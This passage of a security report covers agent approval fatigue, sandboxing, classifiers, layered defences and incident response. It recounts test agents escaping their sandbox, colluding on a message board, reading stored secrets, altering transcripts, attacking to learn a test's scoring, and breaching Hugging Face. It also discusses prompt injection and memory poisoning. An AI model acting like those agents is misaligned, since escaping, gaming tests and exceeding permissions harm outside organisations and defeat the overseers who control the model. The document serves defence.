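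In that experiment, participants who wrote their own rules received fewer approval requests but approved a larger share of the actions they hadn't asked for, among those that reached them. The groups aren't directly comparable, because the rule-writers were asked only about the kinds of action they had chosen to decide case by case. Still, people in the experiment approved many actions they hadn't asked for, even though nobody received enough requests to tire Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25.

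### Ways to ask less

A sandbox is the most dependable of the remedies because its protection against actions inside it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84%. The remaining requests are harder, however. Many are for exceptions to the sandbox, and a person who catches 17% of dangerous commands provides little protection there.

Narrow rules can save users from making the same decision repeatedly. If a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, Yan suggests making a rule that allows them, while messages to anyone new still need approval. The user should confirm such a rule before it takes effect. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A system that learned from those approvals would keep applying decisions the user made while tired.

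Rules also tend to grow because, as Wang and colleagues point out, every click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions and nothing narrows them again. Rules can end up covering whole programming languages, as they do for a number of Claude Code users. Rules that forbid an action don't have this problem, and they don't require the user's attention. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Anthropic that they block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion, in their settings and let auto mode judge the rest.

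Automatic review removes the most requests, but its effect depends on what happens to the actions it flags. Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Yan's automatic reviewer worked in a similar way. It flagged every unrequested action, but the participants then approved almost half of them. Auto mode's classifier usually blocks flagged actions itself, which protects against careless approval but also causes some harmless actions to fail without a person judging them.

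A team can also replace many small decisions with a few larger ones, such as approving a plan before the work starts and reviewing all the changes at the end. Developers seem to want roughly this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Reviewing more work at once takes longer and doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the same survey, 55% found it difficult to review large changes or changes across many files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the agents. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues could examine a whole piece of code for as long as they liked, but they still missed most of the silent defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes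 on those where they didn't. A review at the end is useful only if people have time to do it properly, and irreversible actions still need their own approval requests.

For most teams, the best order is to block what the agent never needs, put routine work in a sandbox, and let a classifier judge what remains. People can then focus on plans and the few actions that are hard to reverse. If that still produces more requests than they can read, the team should reduce what the agent is allowed to do rather than approve more actions automatically, which could let risky actions through without anyone reviewing them.

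### Keeping people alert

Most of these remedies reduce how much attention reviewers need to give. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also want companies to help reviewers stay attentive. They recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and separating the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A missed error could prompt a break or further training.

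Planted errors let a team measure how many dangerous requests its reviewers catch, using dangerous-looking requests that do nothing when approved. Approval rates alone don't show whether a reviewer is careful or careless, as the 97% figure shows. Planted errors might also make problems common enough for reviewers to expect them.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some reason to think that visible failures keep people alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Planting a single error each quarter would therefore probably do little to keep reviewers alert.

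Feedback may have a longer effect. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The study can't separate the effects of feedback and practice, because everyone received both. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so people may become better at catching defects without becoming better at knowing when they have missed one.

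Mitchell and colleagues call monitoring reviewers a form of workplace surveillance and warn that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who feared a bad score might start refusing harmless actions, which would make everyone else lose patience with the checkpoint. Using the results to improve the approval requests rather than to rank reviewers would avoid some of these problems.

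### Should automatic approval be the default?

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it recommended the mode mainly to people who were already skipping permission checks. It said the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action by hand, because the classifier missed 17% of real overreach. In August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. By then, Anthropic had come to believe that most people who approve by hand aren't careful, so the classifier would protect them better despite its mistakes.

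Users' behaviour supports this. A quarter of sessions already started with no checks at all, so for those users a classifier adds a check rather than replacing careful review. Willison (2026), a developer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

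Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes people's skill and awareness. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which describes how operators lose both as a machine takes over routine work, yet still need them for the rare and difficult failures left to them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could lead agents to produce more of it.

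Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that approving routine requests maintains anyone's skills. By the end of a session, the testers had plenty of practice at approving requests, and they were worse at it. Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as limiting what an agent may do without asking and reviewing work in batches, would also remove people from routine approval.

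Wang and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that only the user knows what they want, and that a short request leaves out much of it. A language model that judges an agent's actions has to guess the rest, and an attacker may be able to manipulate the judge as well as the agent. The experiments described earlier support the first point, since monitors missed far fewer actions once users had stated their limits. But this is a reason to ask people to set limits before the work starts, and gives little support to asking them about each command.

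They also cite current practice. Of the 21 commercial agents they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during the work, and they counted none that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That evidence is now out of date. Auto mode, introduced in March, already compared actions with the user's request, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the same kinds of plan.

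Human approval has one advantage that average performance doesn't show. Every copy of a classifier has the same blind spots, so an attacker who found a kind of action that it reliably allowed could use it against many companies without anyone being asked to approve it. That is a good reason to keep a person involved in actions that can't be undone, even if the person usually does worse than the classifier.

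Some of auto mode's users already work this way. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Anthropic that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval before the agent sends a review to a colleague. Both exceptions are sensible, but Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their choices don't show what most users do.

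Automatic approval is easiest to justify for routine commands in software development, where the alternatives are many prompts that users ignore or no check at all. It is harder to justify for the office workers affected by the October change, because the safety figures in Anthropic's article come only from Claude Code. Until someone tests the classifier on office work, companies should still require a person to approve payments and messages to outsiders.

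## Combining the layers and responding to a breach

Adding human review after a classifier can help because each may catch attacks that the other misses. The review adds less if both tend to miss the same attacks.

### What a second check adds

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 professional testers, the classifier missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. The counts show that these failures were linked. If they had been independent, about 9.5% of the dangerous commands would have passed both checks.

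| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Adding the testers therefore raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had done as well on the missed commands as on the whole set, they would have blocked about 16 of them. The testers caught 143 commands in total, more than the classifier missed, but the classifier also blocked nearly all of those 143.

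If every command were different, chance alone would produce so few extra catches less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used, and one or two that looked harmless to everyone could explain the gap. The testers also judged commands that no classifier had checked first, and people who know that software has already checked a command may look at it even less carefully.

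The gain is small mainly because the second check catches only one dangerous command in seven. Overlap between the two checks matters less, since with full independence they would have caught 90.5%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The protection also depends on who has the final say. The 89.6% figure applies if either the classifier or the person can stop a command. If the person could overrule the classifier and decided as the testers did, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both blocked would stay blocked. Auto mode moves towards this arrangement when it falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks. A user who has just seen several blocks may be more careful than the testers, but the participants in Yan's experiment approved almost half of the unrequested actions that an automatic reviewer had flagged. For the most damaging actions, the user waiting for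 the result shouldn't be able to overrule a block.

The chance that every layer fails is closer to the product of their individual failure rates when the layers judge different things. If the support ticket falsely says that the account manager has agreed, that claim could persuade the model, a monitor that reads the ticket and the employee who approves the email. It has no effect on a rule that allows email only to the company's own domain. The rule can still fail, for example if someone has added a careless exception, but a persuasive ticket doesn't make that more likely. A second text classifier would add less protection than the rule, because wording that gets past one classifier may well get past the other.

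### Couplings between layers

Even layers that check different things can fail together if one can switch off another. The clearest case is an approval that lifts the sandbox. Suppose a sandbox stops 99% of attempts to send data out, and a person stops 17% of dangerous requests, as the testers did early in their sessions. If an attack had to get past both, about 0.8% of attempts would succeed. But if the agent can ask the person for permission to run a command outside the sandbox, an attack needs only that approval, and about 83% of attempts could succeed.

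A user who is tricked into bringing in the injection, as in the phishing exercise, weakens several layers at once, because the same user supplies the request that a monitor relies on and answers the approval prompts.

Isolation can also hide an agent's activity from monitoring tools, as Cowork's virtual machine does with endpoint detection software. A security team should therefore arrange another source of live alerts before moving an agent into a virtual machine.

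Anthropic warns of a similar problem between agents. A subagent can protect the main agent by reading an untrusted web page and reporting only the facts. But if the main agent trusts the report more than it would trust the page, any planted text that gets into the report is more dangerous than it was on the page. The main agent should give the report the same level of trust as its source.

Layers may also depend on the same service or credentials. OpenAI's agents exposed several such dependencies in the summer of 2026.

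### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work and ran the agents without the system prompts and automatic action reviews used in its products.

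The case is useful evidence about containment and response, because those have to work whatever causes an agent to misbehave. It provides no evidence of how often planted text takes over an agent.

All three layers were present in some form. The sandbox gave the agents no direct internet access but let them install software through an internal package service, which could reach the internet. Security software monitored the infrastructure. Nobody approved the agents' individual actions, but on-call staff could stop a run.

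| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet through the package service | A team saw disallowed access, but nothing stopped it |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator rights over the service, and a security alert followed | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | The service failed under heavy use, and responders found signs of a takeover | Staff revoked credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests |
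| July 8 | Agents regained internet access through the rebuilt service | Tests continued |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Tests continued |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the runs |
| July 20–21 | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face's breach | OpenAI blocked the test, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

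The package service was a permitted route, much like the approved address through which files left Cowork. During the July rebuild, OpenAI fixed the weakness that responders had found and restricted some requests, but left the service connected to the internet. The agents found other weaknesses in the service within about a day of the restart. Loading it with packages in advance and then disconnecting it would have been less convenient, but would have removed this route even if the software had further flaws. OpenAI removed the service from the test environment only after July 20.

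The warnings also came early enough to act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' improvised message board or its significance, although a team had seen it in use in late May. OpenAI also says its current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but they weren't running on the tests. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI had since tuned the monitors knowing what had happened. Staff had also let the run continue after the June 27 alert, two weeks before the breach, so another warning wouldn't have helped if they had made the same decision again.

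OpenAI has changed that default. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sound rule for a test that someone can restart the next day, but it would be harder to apply to every alert from a monitor like auto mode's, where about nine in ten blocks may be false alarms.

Even on July 19, the investigation was reasonably quick by human standards, but the response was slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container.

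*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a separate account by two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, often recognising that this was out of scope.

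In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it doubted that it had permission, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead on their shared message board. The second agent had no authority to give that permission. An outside attacker who could post to the board might have used the same weakness to inject instructions, although nobody has shown that one did. Some agents refused to take part.

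Wijk and colleagues didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of who knew what, and when, depends on OpenAI's own statements. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and expect some errors remain. Their conclusions about the scale of the cooperation are still well supported, because they had both the messages and the agents' reasoning.

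### Responding to a suspected compromise

If an alert shows that the support agent has tried to send several customers' account histories to an unknown address, the operator should stop the agent from outside by pausing its machine or cutting its network connection. Asking the agent to stop is unreliable because the attacker's instructions are still in its context. Pausing the machine is better than deleting it, since deletion destroys evidence.

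The operator must also stop any subagents, scheduled jobs and other agents that have read the same ticket, which requires an up-to-date list of what is running. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down every workload using the family of research models involved, but it later found another version and shut that down on July 29. It is building a tool that can halt tests by the type of task or agent.

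Next, the operator should revoke every credential the agent could have read, whether or not the logs show that it used them. This is much easier if each agent has its own credentials. Cowork sessions use a limited token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's access. Many of OpenAI's test agents shared one credential for the package service, so nobody could revoke it for just one of them. The operator should also replace any key that can issue new credentials, because an agent that has copied such a key can restore its own access.

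Responders should preserve the logs before rebuilding anything. They need the agent's tool calls, the text it read, the network traffic and the approvals people gave, ideally from systems the agent couldn't change. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the agents' transcripts, though all the alterations they detected were small tests. Comparing the agent's own record with logs from the network and outside services makes such changes easier to find.

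Once the agent is stopped and the evidence is safe, responders can search for what it wrote, including files, settings, user accounts, scheduled jobs, and messages to people or other agents. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. What an agent leaves behind can be dangerous long after it has stopped. On July 19, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in storage.

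The company has to extend the search beyond its own systems. If the support agent sent any histories, the company must tell the affected customers and may be able to ask the recipient's email provider for help. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, four days before OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data.

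### Checking memory before a restart

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the state of a long project. If planted text gets into these notes, which is called memory poisoning, the agent reads it again every time it starts. The support agent might have saved a false note that an outside address belongs to the company's auditors. Deleting the ticket and starting a new session would leave the note in place, and the agent might act on it weeks later.

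Besides saved memory, Anthropic lists project instruction files, mounted folders and the stored state of scheduled agents as places to check. A person should compare all of these with a copy from before the agent first read the hostile text. If nobody can establish when that was, it is safer to start with empty memory and restore only the entries that someone can confirm. Asking the agent to clean its own memory is a poor substitute, because the suspect notes may influence what it keeps.

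Recording where each memory came from would make this much faster. If the note about the auditors is labelled as coming from a customer's ticket, the operator can find it by searching for everything derived from that ticket. The software could also require approval before it saves anything from an outside source as a lasting instruction.

Before restarting the agent, the operator should repeat the action that succeeded, using harmless data, and confirm that the new limits stop it. They should also look for other ways to reach the same result, since fixing one flaw may not block them all. The agent can then restart with fewer permissions than before and regain the rest gradually.

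### What governments and industry recommend

On May 1, 2026, six government cyber security agencies from five countries published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; announced in CISA, 2026). A month later, the Frontier Model Forum published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which gives the industry's view.

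| Subject | Six agencies | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable work | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Depends on the balance of risk and usefulness |
| Access | Minimum rights and short-lived credentials | Minimum rights, with limits on risky combinations of access |
| Monitoring | Several independent monitors, and no write access to logs | Classifiers as a supplement to fixed controls |
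| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions, with a warning about fatigue |
| Recovery | Tested response plans and the ability to roll back | Audit logs that support an investigation |

Both documents recommend fixed controls outside the model, and the evidence strongly supports this. The forum says security shouldn't rely on detection alone while research on injection is still maturing. The adaptive tests of monitors and the phishing exercise support the same conclusion.

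The agencies' restriction to low-risk tasks is much stricter than current practice. Taken literally, it would rule out a support agent that reads customers' accounts. The restriction is a sensible starting point for an organisation that can't yet say what its agents can reach, but risk depends on an agent's permissions as well as its task. An agent that repairs code in a disposable machine may be safer than one that only sorts email but has access to the whole mailbox. The agencies' advice to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility is more useful than the general limit.

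For higher-risk uses, the forum recommends that an agent not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these should prevent planted text from causing a data leak. For example, an email agent could be limited to reading messages from trusted senders, accessing only part of the inbox, or sending only to approved recipients.

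This is a good rule, but blocking all outside communication is harder than it sounds. Cowork could contact only approved addresses, and OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet connection, yet data leaked from both systems. The rule also protects only against data theft. An agent with no outside connection can still delete the files it works on or give its user a false answer.

Human approval is the weakest part of the agencies' advice. They suggest requiring it for actions such as outbound network connections, system resets and the deletion of critical records. Resets are rare enough for someone to examine each one, but a coding agent may make hundreds of connections a day, and the results on approval fatigue suggest that people would soon approve them by habit. The forum acknowledges that approvals which people click through may create an "illusion of oversight", but it doesn't settle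 how approval should be designed. The agencies sensibly insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

For moderately risky actions, the agencies also suggest approval by several agents, with a person added when the stakes are high. But agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that an action is acceptable, particularly if they read one another's messages. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack quickly joined it. Different models that judge separately may do better, but a rule that doesn't depend on any model's judgement is a more reliable second check.

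The agencies' advice on logs is sounder. They recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. In their example, an agent that installs security updates receives a request that also tells it to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them because its permissions allow it to. These measures rarely interfere with an agent's work, since an agent hardly ever needs to delete its own records.

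### A coding agent on a laptop

If a developer's agent fixes bugs reported by the public, the safest practical arrangement is to run the whole agent program in a container or virtual machine on the laptop. The only folder inside is a copy of the project with its secrets removed. A proxy outside the machine adds a short-lived credential that allows changes only to the branch for the current task.

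The agent can reach the code host and a source of approved packages. Requests to any other address fail without an approval prompt, and an administrator or the developer can add allowed addresses only outside the session. Commands can't run outside the sandbox. A classifier checks the remaining actions against the developer's request and the project's written limits, and the developer approves the plan, any new package and the final changes.

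If a bug report contains an instruction to send out the developer's cloud credentials, the agent won't find them. If the instruction is to upload the project to a stranger's site, the proxy blocks the upload. The agent might instead try to use the code host, so the proxy must check the account and branch as well as the address.

The main remaining risk is that a compromised agent adds a subtle fault to the code, which the developer later accepts and runs with full access. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most silent defects even though nobody had tried to hide them. Running automatic tests on a separate machine without secrets reduces the damage from bad code, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. Changes to login, payment or build systems should therefore go to a second reviewer who didn't work with the agent.

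### An office assistant with email

An assistant that reads incoming email, searches company files and sends replies has all three parts of the trifecta. It is safer to split the work between two agents. One reads messages from outsiders and drafts replies, with access only to the records of the customer concerned. The other searches internal files but never receives outside email. Neither needs general web access, which is a risk because opening an address can send data to whoever runs the site.

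An administrator decides which recipients are approved. The office worker must approve messages to anyone else, and sees the full text, attachments and address as the software will send them. Payments happen in a separate system. The assistant can't save anything from an outside email as a standing instruction unless the worker confirms it.

Approval alone would be a weak defence. Suppose an attacker sends the same planted email to 1,000 companies, and five of their assistants (0.5%) follow it and try to write to a new address. If users approve 40% of the requests, as Yan's participants did when asked about every action, two of the five companies would lose data. If administrators instead blocked the assistants from writing to new recipients, none of these messages would go out, but staff would have to write to new contacts themselves.

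Replies are harder to secure because the attacker may be the person who wrote in, and the assistant's job is to answer them. This is why the drafting agent should have so little access. If it can read only the attacker's own customer record, it can't reveal anyone else's. The remaining risk is mostly deception. The assistant might promise a refund the company doesn't owe, leave an urgent complaint out of its summary, or forward a false invoice to a colleague who trusts it. An attacker may also take over an approved correspondent's account. Staff should confirm changes of bank details, and any other claim that would be costly if false, through a channel the assistant doesn't control.

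### An unattended server agent

Suppose an agent updates the software packages that a company's products use overnight, while nobody is awake to approve its actions. It reads release notes from many outside projects. Any action that needs approval should therefore fail or wait until morning. The agent can propose changes but can't release them.

Each run starts in a new virtual machine with few features, current security fixes and a fixed time limit. The machine holds no lasting credentials. A separate service downloads and checks packages before the run, and the agent can read the stored copies but can't make the service fetch anything else. Logs go straight to a system where the agent can't change or delete them. Any memory the agent uses comes from a copy that a person has reviewed.

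The monitor needs the power to stop the run, because a warning sent overnight gives no protection if nobody reads it until morning. It should automatically pause the machine after several blocked actions or any attempt to reach a forbidden network address. If the company relies on an on-call engineer instead, the agent can keep acting until the engineer responds. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds would make about 180 calls in half an hour, and about 2,000 in the five and a half hours between OpenAI's July 19 alert and the first steps to stop the runs.

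False alarms will sometimes trigger an automatic pause that ruins a night's work, which is usually acceptable for updates that can wait a day. But stopping an agent that keeps a hospital system or a power network running could itself cause harm. Such a system needs a safe fallback that works without the agent, and an operator who can't provide one shouldn't leave the agent unattended.

The remaining risks are a new flaw in the isolation software and a harmful update that looks normal in the morning. The company can limit the first by keeping the machine away from its production network and other sensitive systems. For the second, it can release updates to a few computers at first and keep the previous version ready, but a package that causes harm only later could still get through.
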